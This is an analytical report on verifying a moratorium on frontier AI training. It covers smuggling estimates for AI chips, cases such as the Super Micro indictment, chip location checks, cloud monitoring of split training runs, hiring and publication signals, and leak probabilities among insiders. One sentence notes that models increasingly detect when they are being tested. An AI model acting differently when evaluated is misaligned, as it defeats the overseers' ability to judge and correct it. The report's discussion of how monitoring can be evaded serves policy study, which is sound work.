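Counting chips in H100-equivalents also understates what some of them can do. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with weak arithmetic and fast memory, to comply with the export rules. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. This would matter under a moratorium because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate rollouts.

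These totals are now out of date. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. That implies a total of about 44 million, though the 12 million may include unfinished sites. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) estimates that quarterly additions are growing 2.5-fold a year. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Google's chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in one fiscal quarter of 2026. If 22% of the 44 million total is still untraced, that is close to 10 million H100-equivalents.

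### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist in 2025. The report estimates that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. It multiplies the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses the same method, with ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives a total of nearly 120,000 chips.

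Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended this estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI then made its own. In H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges, the three compare as follows:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| Zakaria | Based on Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

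Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and divided by the share of smuggling that becomes public. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the average sales of each, as CNAS had. The first method gave a central estimate of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

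The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both draw on the same newspaper investigations and probably count some of the same chips. The share of smuggling that comes to light is also close to a guess. Epoch AI allows anything from 10% to 80%, with a middle value of 25% that it took partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Over that range, the true total varies from 1.25 times the known cases (at 80%) to ten times (at 10%).

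Even at the low end, a stock of 290,000 H100-equivalents could complete three runs of 10^27 FLOP in a year, but no single buyer holds all of these chips. One Chinese seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Someone would have to combine many such orders to train a frontier model.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, relays a more recent press report that one intermediary helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, compared with 157,000 on Epoch AI's entire list of diverted chips. Some chips may be in both counts, but if the report is right, a great deal of smuggling had gone unnoticed when Epoch AI compiled its list.

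Official trade statistics provide a separate check, because every shipment should appear twice, as one country's export and another's import. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such gaps can have ordinary causes, such as the two customs services classifying the same goods differently, but this one is very large.

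Comparing Malaysian and Chinese trade statistics works because smugglers had a reason to lie to Malaysian authorities but not to Chinese ones, since selling the restricted chips is legal in China. If China joined a moratorium and outlawed undeclared chips, its importers would have to lie too, and the gap in the statistics might disappear even if the smuggling continued.

### What exposed three smuggling operations

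American prosecutors brought the largest case in March 2026, when they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that he and others sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a pass-through company in 2024 and 2025, and that brokers then diverted most of them to China. The servers contained roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Press reports cited by Grunewald identify the pass-through company as OBON, a firm in Bangkok.

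Servers worth that much would have needed over 100 MW, a large share of the few hundred megawatts available to all the data centres in the buyer's country, and prosecutors say the buyer had no capacity to store or use them. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public. According to the indictment, $510 million worth of the servers went to China in the spring of 2025, about ten months before the charges. At the average price in the case, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, which could have finished a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 100 days.

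In the second case, Hao Global, a small Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling. The Justice Department says that between October 2024 and May 2025 they used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Investigators found that the company had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Epoch AI infers from the plea agreement that 1,776 chips were probably smuggled successfully.

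In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people behind ALX Solutions, a California company, with sending chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged scheme lasted from October 2022 to July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates its size at about 1,600 H100s. An American export officer had looked for one of the company's supposed customers in Singapore and found no such firm at the address.

Power shortfalls, bank transfers and visits to empty addresses are all good evidence that a moratorium's verifier could also collect. But the investigators in these cases could question American companies and use American courts to compel them to cooperate. They also usually found the evidence after the chips had left. Earlier inspection does not guarantee that chips won't be diverted. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff came to see the equipment installed, yet Epoch AI includes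 the order's 2,400 chips in its list of diversions.

Customs officers intercept some shipments. In June 2026, Malaysia seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that had been declared as computer components (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second interception, of a shipment labelled "electric components". Together the two shipments were worth about $25 million, less than 1% of the gap in the trade statistics.

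Public records sometimes reveal more about chip smuggling than border checks do. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to map how restricted chips reach China, including purchases by universities. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese resellers offering restricted chips to Russian buyers. These cases may make detection look easier than it would be during a moratorium, because smugglers who need customers have to advertise, while a state smuggling chips for its own secret project would not. Estimating how many chips such a state could divert requires forecasting.

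### The Khan network and the BBC China

Front companies are an old problem in arms control. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, brought uranium centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s and later ran a network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. These centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in bombs. Khan's deputy, B. S. A. Tahir, used a computer company in Dubai as a front and ordered thousands of centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. The factory later said it had thought the parts were oil and gas equipment.

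In October 2003, German and Italian authorities stopped the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying those parts from Dubai to Libya. In a speech the following February, President George W. Bush said the manifest listed the containers as full of "used machine parts". Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

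American and British intelligence officers knew which ship to stop from years of penetrating the network, not from the shipment's paperwork. By then the network had been selling for well over a decade. Each supplier saw one plausible order, and only someone who saw several orders together, or had a source inside the network, would understand what they were for.

AI chips are easier to track than centrifuge parts because only a few companies can supply frontier chips, and they know how many they have sold. Many workshops can machine a metal tube for a centrifuge. But a violator's chip purchases are harder to spot, because thousands of lawful businesses buy the same chips, whereas a centrifuge rotor has few innocent uses. Seizing smuggled chips from a ship would prove that someone had lied to customs, but not that anyone was training a forbidden model.

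### Innocent reasons for missing chips

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how hard it can be to interpret a gap between the chips a company imported and the chips an audit finds. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000 of them. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more of the company's warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

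The missing 50,000 chips, equivalent to 111,000 H100s, make up almost two fifths of the known diversions in Epoch AI's April estimate, though Epoch AI allowed that none of them may have gone to China. Nvidia's word is weak evidence because it had sold Megaspeed the chips. An independent inspector with a list of serial numbers could have settled the question by checking the warehouses.

Delays between sale and use make far more chips appear to be missing. Assuming installation takes three months, Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 customers had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s but were running only 16 million. The 4 million awaiting installation were nearly as many as the whole untraced remainder. A verifier who compared sales with working data centres would find a gap of that size even if everyone was honest.

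Companies also stockpile chips. The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by early March 2026, then paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November, awaiting the same approval. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so this lawful stockpile alone could support 75 year-long training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

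Resale also makes honest owners look suspicious. Chips often pass through a server assembler, a distributor and a leasing company before anyone uses them. According to Grunewald, most smuggling cases involve a little-known company that orders far more chips than it has an obvious use for. Many honest cloud start-ups fit that description in their first year. Assuming that they are smugglers would be similar to the mistake American analysts made with Iraq's aluminium tubes, when they inferred a nuclear purpose from a purchase that had another explanation.

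Some lawful buyers have to keep their purchases secret. In May 2026 the White House approved a classified request for $9 billion to buy AI chips for American spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (*White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*). Congress still had to agree, but the administration was already moving $800 million from other budgets. The $9 billion would buy about 290,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues use, though part of the money is for the power and cooling that newer chips need. Officials wanted the chips mainly to run existing models on secret intelligence, in data centres cut off from the internet.

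To a rival's analysts, this request would look much like a hidden training programme, because the order is large, the location is undisclosed and questions go unanswered. The public learned of it only because officials talked to reporters. Under a moratorium, the United States could declare how many chips its agencies hold and let inspectors count them without seeing the work. Intelligence agencies would dislike even that much disclosure, and China's agencies would presumably claim the same exemption.

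Evidence of smuggling may be a false positive for secret training. A Chinese company that buys banned chips breaks American export law, but it may want them only to serve its customers, which most moratoriums would permit. According to filings that Grunewald describes, Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Even if the filings are accurate, a verifier can infer from such a chain that someone wanted to hide the purchase, but not what the chips compute.

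### Chips bought before the moratorium

A treaty can require makers to record every new chip, seal it for the journey and deliver it to a monitored building. For chips already sold, it would have to rely on owners to declare them, and a violator would leave some out. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the search for existing chips as a separate task, and expect it to be the first to become impossible as thresholds fall. If tracking of new chips works, inspectors have to finish that search only once. However, a government that expected a moratorium could buy extra chips and scatter them before the negotiations ended. Those chips would eventually wear out, though better training methods could make them more useful in the meantime.

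Inspectors could use makers' sales lists to pick serial numbers at random from all the chips ever sold, then ask each owner to produce the chip. If a violator had hidden 8,000 of 20.2 million chips, about 7,600 such checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This is a modest amount of work for a worldwide search, and inspectors would not need to know where the hidden site is.

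Innocent cases are again the problem. If owners cannot produce 1% of their chips because they have scrapped, resold or mislaid them, the 7,600 checks would turn up about 76 innocent gaps and three guilty ones. Inspectors could rule out many of the 76 if owners had to keep broken chips for inspection. This rule would be easy to introduce, but it would come too late for chips already thrown away.

### Checking where chips are

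Location checks would do by network what an inspector does with a list of serial numbers. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports growing interest among American policymakers in using them against smuggling. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Since no signal in the cable can outrun light in glass, about 200,000 kilometres per second,

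distance to chip ≤ 200,000 km per second × round-trip time / 2

If a chip replies within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shanghai, more than 3,700 kilometres from a server in Kuala Lumpur, needs at least 37 milliseconds to reply. Someone trying to cheat can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but making it seem nearer requires copying the key to a device close to the server.

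This would have quickly answered the question about Megaspeed if the chips had been switched on and connected. It would have helped less in the other cases above, because chips in a Hong Kong warehouse cannot respond and chips in a spy agency's isolated network are not allowed to. A chip that stops responding might be broken or on its way to a hidden site, so each case needs a visit or an explanation. The owner of a smuggled chip will not connect it at all.

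Timing is also too imprecise for much of what a moratorium requires. An error of one millisecond shifts a chip's estimated location by 100 kilometres. That may be accurate enough to keep chips out of a particular country, but it cannot show which of two buildings in a city they are in. A state could train in secret on its own territory while keeping its chips within the permitted distance. Location checks would therefore be most useful as an inventory of declared sites, where inspectors could ask why chips had stopped responding. They would add little for the millions of chips already sold without a protected key, unless owners brought them in for inspectors to count and seal.

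## Cloud bills, hiring, publications and model releases

A violator who rents computing power does not have to buy chips or build a data center, so customs records and satellite images would not reveal the project. It would still leave traces in ordinary business records, because the violator has to pay for the chips by the hour, recruit engineers, and decide what to publish and when to release a model.

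### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud customer has to tell the provider in advance how many chips it wants, of which type and for how long. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), providers also measure traffic between machines, data entering and leaving, and energy use to maintain their equipment. Some also track how heavily each chip is used. Providers do not look at the customer's code or data.

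These records put an upper limit on the size of a run. The bill for the 29-day run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s would show about seven million chip-hours, with heavy traffic between the machines throughout. A large inference service could use as many chip-hours with less traffic between machines.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this kind of monitoring as usable today. The main gap in this monitoring is coverage, because each provider sees only its own customers, and chips that a company or government owns don't generate cloud bills. Billing records are therefore most useful to a government monitoring developers who rent chips within its borders. A foreign rival would need a treaty or espionage to see them.

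A 2023 US executive order required reports on large computing clusters and identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that cloud reporting is practical to administer, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if customers lied.

### Customers who split a large run

The obvious way to defeat a reporting threshold is to stay below it several times over. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a bank's reporting limit. They consider three cases:

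- The customer trains for a while under one account, then continues from the half-trained model under another account or with another provider.
- Several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates.
- The customer disguises training as inference or as non-AI work, such as a weather simulation.

The detection method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers verify their customers' identities, and that they share reports on large workloads. It also assumes that a developer wants the finished model within about 18 months. The method is meant to make a secret run take three years or more, by which time the rest of the field would have overtaken it.

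The method has two stages. A provider first compares each workload with three thresholds, for total computation, computing speed and traffic between machines. A workload above all three counts as training, and one above only one or two counts as "potentially training". The threshold for total computation is 10^24 FLOP for a legal limit of 10^26, low enough to catch the smaller pieces of a split run. The second stage adds up a customer's suspicious workloads if they follow one another, or if they run simultaneously and exchange a lot of data. If the combined computation or speed is too high, an inspector takes a closer look.

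Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical. Splitting a training run over time does not change the total computation it uses, and disguising a workload can add activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs. But they ran no experiments, and they accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations.

That drawback would be serious during a moratorium that allows inference. A company that rented 10,000 H100s only to answer its customers' queries would exceed 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months, and the method would flag it. The method's speed threshold would flag the company sooner. To keep a 10^26 FLOP run from finishing within three years, the threshold has to be about the speed of 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. For the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, it drops to 27 H100s, which a small start-up might rent.

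The alarm would then have to be followed by a test that distinguishes training from inference. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from the kind of data cloud providers collect, but only in a cooperative setting. Their accuracy falls when a customer splits the training between providers.

The method is most likely to fail when a model is trained at several sites at once. Sites ordinarily exchange updates after every training step, but Seferis and Fist describe experiments that cut this traffic by a factor of about 500. For a model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each, trained for 100,000 steps, each site would normally send about 200,000 terabytes. The same reduction would bring that down to about 400. A provider could still notice 400 terabytes, particularly if the data left at regular intervals, but many video companies send as much.

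Those experiments used only four servers with eight H100s each and models of up to a billion parameters, so Seferis and Fist doubted that the technique would work at the frontier. They name training with almost no communication as the one case their method cannot handle. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that recent advances have made large runs on scattered hardware more feasible, which weakens Seferis and Fist's conclusion.

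The method also depends on knowing who the customer is. It searches one customer's workloads at a time, so a violator with several convincing front companies would look like several smaller customers. The chip smugglers succeeded with such companies, which suggests that checking a name and a billing address would not be enough. Ansari describes stricter checks that also cover a customer's real owners, key staff and stated purpose.

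### What bank reporting suggests

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), a plan for a global pause button, borrows customer checks from banking. Cloud providers would have to link all use to verified identities, report suspicious activity, and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone they could not identify. Banks have done similar work for decades, so their track record gives some idea of how well the same checks might work for cloud providers.

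American financial institutions report cash transactions above $10,000. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* explains that they also add up a customer's smaller cash transactions on the same day, even across accounts and locations. Adding them up is the banking equivalent of Seferis and Fist's second stage. Institutions file a separate report when they find a customer's activity suspicious.

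According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime office received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports that year. The FBI arrested 5,957 people in cases tied to either kind of report, or one for every 4,400 reports. Suspicious activity reports alone outnumbered those arrests by 800 to one. Neither ratio is a false alarm rate, because other agencies also use the reports and one case may involve many of them. The first ratio also includes cash reports, which don't allege wrongdoing.

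The reports are more useful for investigating suspects than for finding them. Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations the US tax authority opened that year began with one of these reports, but in 88.6% the main suspect already had at least one on file. If cloud records work the same way, they would rarely expose a secret project by themselves, but a verifier could use them to check a tip from an employee or a rival's intelligence service. Providers would have to keep the records for years.

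Each bank sees only its own customers, so investigators can also send a suspect's name to nearly 14,000 financial institutions through FinCEN and ask which of them hold an account. In fiscal year 2025 they submitted the names of 6,883 suspects and got 64,259 matches, about nine for each. A verifier investigating a suspected AI developer would need to ask perhaps ten cloud providers.

Incentives partly explain the false reports. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties that year, so a bank has good reason to report a doubtful customer, and an unnecessary report does it little harm. FinCEN has since tried to reduce the reporting burden. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* describes guidance that banks need not report possible structuring unless they have information pointing to it. Cloud providers facing large fines would presumably over-report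 too.

Checking customers' identities would still be much less of a burden than in banking if the threshold were high. Even if customers rented all of the world's roughly 44 million H100-equivalents in blocks of 2,700, there would be only about 16,000 customers to check. With blocks of 27, there could be 1.6 million. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that identity checks suit training better than inference, because a training customer is usually large and commits to a long job, while inference consists of many small automated requests. Monitoring those requests would also intrude much more on users' privacy.

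### Job advertisements and researchers who disappear

Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek advertised senior jobs in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) inferred from the advertisements that the company was planning a data centre there. Until then, Xu had assumed that DeepSeek's data centres were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing (*Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, 2026).

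Yicai's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure* reports that by August DeepSeek was looking for specialists in electrical engineering, cooling and automation for large-scale construction. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* relays a Bloomberg report on the project's size, which DeepSeek had not announced. Part of the site should open by the end of 2027, so the April advertisements gave about 20 months' warning.

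Job advertisements can also show how a company gets its computing power and what it is working on. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Moonshot was recruiting someone to buy cloud computing, while MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, was recruiting for its own data centres. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) cited 17 openings as a sign that DeepSeek was moving towards AI agents.

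Anyone can collect hiring evidence, so it appeals to journalists and outside researchers. But an inference service needs the same electricians and cooling engineers as a training project, and a company may advertise for researchers it wants only for permitted safety work. DeepSeek was not trying to hide, but a secret project could recruit through personal contacts or under another company's name, and a state could reassign people it already employs.

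The departure of well-known researchers is harder to hide. Perhaps tens of thousands of people at most could advance the frontier, few enough for an intelligence agency to follow many of them. If 50 specialists in large-scale training left different companies within a few months and none turned up at a new employer, a rival would want to know where they had gone.

But a moratorium would make such disappearances common. Scher (2026) guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If the number of researchers fell in proportion, at least 18,000 out of 20,000 would leave the field. A secret team of 200 would make up about 1% of those who left, and most of the others would have taken jobs in banking, gone back to university or retired on their shares.

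Scher's paper lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, several of which could apply to secret training. Intelligence agencies could look for payments that suggest chip rentals or hiring. Inspectors could interview researchers about their work since the restrictions began, with an official from the researcher's country present to prevent misconduct. Undercover officers could pose as recruiters for a secret project to find out who would join. At known AI companies, resident auditors could watch the work, and at least five employees from different divisions could periodically sign statements that no forbidden research was under way.

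Scher considers those signed statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator, and expects intelligence gathering and whistleblowers to be the best ways to find covert projects. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression. Tracking thousands of people because of what they know is very intrusive, and nearly all of them would be innocent.

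AI may soon weaken the hiring signal. Scher points out that once AI systems can do most AI research, a violator will need chips but few human experts. Such research does not always need many chips either. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Testing whether a method still works at frontier scale takes far more chips, so a team that avoided notice while experimenting would become easier to find later.

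### The physicist who noticed missing papers

A secret project can also reveal itself when its members stop publishing. The best-known example involves Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who in 1940 helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, he looked through foreign scientific journals and found nothing new on nuclear fission. According to Scientific Russia's *Georgij Flerov*, the researchers who used to write about it had stopped publishing too. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on an atomic bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

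He was right that American physicists had been withholding their results. In *Secrets*, Bernstein gives the example of two letters reporting the discovery of plutonium. The researchers sent them to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war.

Flyorov's inference was strong because he knew what normal publication looked like. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* notes that foreign journals had regularly carried articles on uranium before the war. The whole field then went quiet within a couple of years, just after a discovery that should have produced a rush of papers.

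Even so, the silence had possible innocent explanations. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work, and the Americans might have done the same. Flyorov's discovery had also drawn no response in the United States. According to an account quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, this helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb was coming, but the bookseller points out that Stalin's pact with Hitler was a good reason not to reply to a Soviet paper.

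The missing papers also could not show how far a project had got. Flyorov noticed that papers were missing in Germany too, but Soviet scientists later discovered that the German bomb project had not advanced very far, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

The letter probably did not change Soviet policy. The museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Rudolf Peierls, reviewing a history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, writes that Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. A government could act on that report with much more confidence than on an absence of published papers.

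Flyorov's method would work badly on today's leading AI companies, which already keep most of their training methods secret. If 95% of violators and 90% of innocent companies publish nothing about how they train their models, silence has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, which makes it very weak evidence of a violation. A moratorium would weaken this evidence further, because law-abiding researchers would stop publishing on forbidden topics and, under Scher's proposals, officials would review other sensitive papers before publication.

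The method could still work on groups that publish a lot, such as university laboratories and the Chinese companies that release their models openly. For instance, a verifier could record who writes about training models across scattered sites, and notice if one country's authors all stopped while the topic remained legal. The violator could defeat the test by having those authors keep publishing minor results.

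During a moratorium, published papers may be better evidence of violations than an absence of papers. Scher expects some people to defy the restrictions openly, perhaps for ideological reasons, and to publish what they find. The IAEA already collects scientific literature as part of its nuclear safeguards, and an AI inspectorate could do the same. This would catch people who violate the moratorium openly, but not a state that is careful to hide its research.

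### What a new model reveals about when it was trained

A released model is the most public trace, because anyone with access can test it. Scher suggests that outside evaluators look for unexplained gains, such as a model released during a moratorium that is much better than its predecessor, but considers such gains only a reason to investigate. Nobody can yet reliably predict how good a model should be for a given amount of computation, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

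A model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data end, seems to be more direct evidence. A model may accurately describe events after the halt because it has a search tool or because the developer's instructions mention them, so evaluators would have to test it without either. If it can still describe those events, somebody has changed its parameters since the halt.

But adding recent knowledge takes very little computation. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Updating a model of 100 billion parameters with 10 billion tokens of news therefore takes

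6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

which 10,000 H100s could finish in about 25 minutes. That is below every threshold in the proposals compared earlier, including the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22. A late cut-off would be damning under a complete ban on training, but under a ban on large runs it shows only that some training took place. It is also easy to suppress, since the developer can leave recent text out of the data.

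### Releases soon after a pause

If a company releases a much stronger model just after a pause ends, rivals will suspect that it never stopped. Whether that suspicion is reasonable depends on how long companies normally take to release a model after training it.

The few documented gaps between training and release vary widely. A comment on the forum post *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* puts the gap for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about seven months, from the end of pretraining in August 2022 to release in March 2023. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the comment gives possible gaps of two, five, six or nine months, because the company's chief executive said only that training took place 9 to 12 months earlier and did not make clear which of two versions he meant.

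Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a similar range in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its public announcement. This interval is slightly different, because a capability can appear before training ends, and a company can announce a model before releasing it.

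With gaps this long between pretraining and release, a short pause is almost impossible to check from release dates. If a company paused for six months and released a model a month later, pretraining could have ended just before the pause began (a seven-month gap, like GPT-4's) or in the fifth month of the pause (a two-month gap).

A longer pause makes it easier to infer when a model was trained. A developer who waited until the pause ended would need about a month for a 10^25 FLOP run on 10,000 H100s, and at least two more months before release if the shortest documented gap between training and release is a guide. A model released within three months of the end of a year-long pause was therefore probably not trained after it. If the model was trained before the pause, the company must have held it for more than a year, longer than any of the gaps above. Such a release would justify asking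 for the training records, though a company that had promised to pause might well have held back a finished model for safety tests.

Releases are also so frequent that one soon after a pause is unremarkable. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts 12 flagship models from seven large developers in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. At the 2026 rate, an average developer releases one about every 55 days. If releases came at random, a developer would have a 42% chance of releasing a model in any given 30 days, whether or not it had just ended a pause. This also applies to the models OpenAI released after it resumed training in 2026.

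Release dates can also depend on law and marketing. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by four American companies and found that the companies had sometimes delayed or withheld models in Europe. An analyst should at least use a model's earliest release date anywhere in the world.

### Lawful improvements that look like forbidden training

A model that has clearly improved during a moratorium may still have come from a lawful run, partly because algorithms improve. If the threefold yearly saving in compute described earlier continued, a lawful run just under 10^25 FLOP would after two years match a run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP from before the moratorium. An evaluator who judged the model by the older standard would wrongly conclude that its developer had used about nine times the permitted compute.

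Distillation can have the same effect. The developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one, which takes much less computation than developing the same skills from scratch. The larger model may date from before the moratorium or belong to a competitor. Distillation is still training, so a complete ban would cover it, but a FLOP threshold might not. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on developers' own figures, and that none can independently check whether a developer has used distillation to stay under a threshold.

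Some improvements involve no training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a finished model performs better when it uses more computation on each question, for example by reasoning for longer or comparing many attempts. One such technique raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to the level of OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Giving a model tools also helps. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.

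An evaluator can remove some of these effects by testing the old and new models without tools and with the same number of tokens per question. An improvement that remains under these conditions probably comes from changed parameters. It could still result from a better algorithm or from distillation, and the evaluator would need the developer's own records of the run to tell which.

None of these tests work on a model the violator never releases. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a project that achieved human-level AI to keep it secret for longer than usual while using it to automate their own research. A state that wanted a secret model for military planning or code-breaking would have even less reason to give outsiders access to it.

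## Whistleblowers, defectors and industrial espionage cases

An employee can reveal the existence of a model that a violator never releases and that outside evaluators therefore cannot test. The employee may also know what the chips are computing, how large the run is and whether the managers realise that they are breaking the moratorium. Instruments cannot detect what the managers know, which is what distinguishes deliberate cheating from a mistake.

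People are also the least predictable source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists whistleblower programmes among the checks that states could set up soonest, because they need no new technology. But it calls their effectiveness unclear, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. Kimpson tried to hide training from a current sensor 188 times and counted the alarms, but nobody can run a similar test of whether frightened engineers would report a violation.

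### The chance that someone talks

A simple model shows why the number of insiders matters. Suppose that n people know about a secret run, and that each of them independently reveals it with probability q in any one year. The chance that nobody talks is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.1%, one insider in a thousand talks each year. With 50 insiders, the chance of a leak in a year is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. With 1,000 insiders, it is 63%. For other periods, the exponent is the number of insiders, n, multiplied by the number of years. The first two periods below are how long 10,000 H100s take to complete runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

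| Insiders | 29 days | 290 days | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% | 4% | 5% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 55% | 63% | 95% |

A small team would probably finish even the longer training run without a leak. Planning and construction add time, but they also add people who know only part of the project.

The figures for 1,000 insiders are probably too high, because a violator can lower both q and n. A government can lower q by choosing staff with a record of loyalty and relatives at home, and it can lower n by compartmentalizing the work. If only 50 of the 1,000 staff know that the work is forbidden, and the rest believe they are serving customers or working on an exempt project, the yearly risk falls back towards 5%.

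Fear also makes insiders' choices depend on each other. Suppose there is an even chance that the project frightens everyone into silence, and otherwise each insider has a 0.2% chance of talking each year. The average is still 0.1% a year, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 people over three years is 50%, compared with 95% if they chose independently. Dependence can also make leaks more likely, when one person's disclosure encourages colleagues to come forward.

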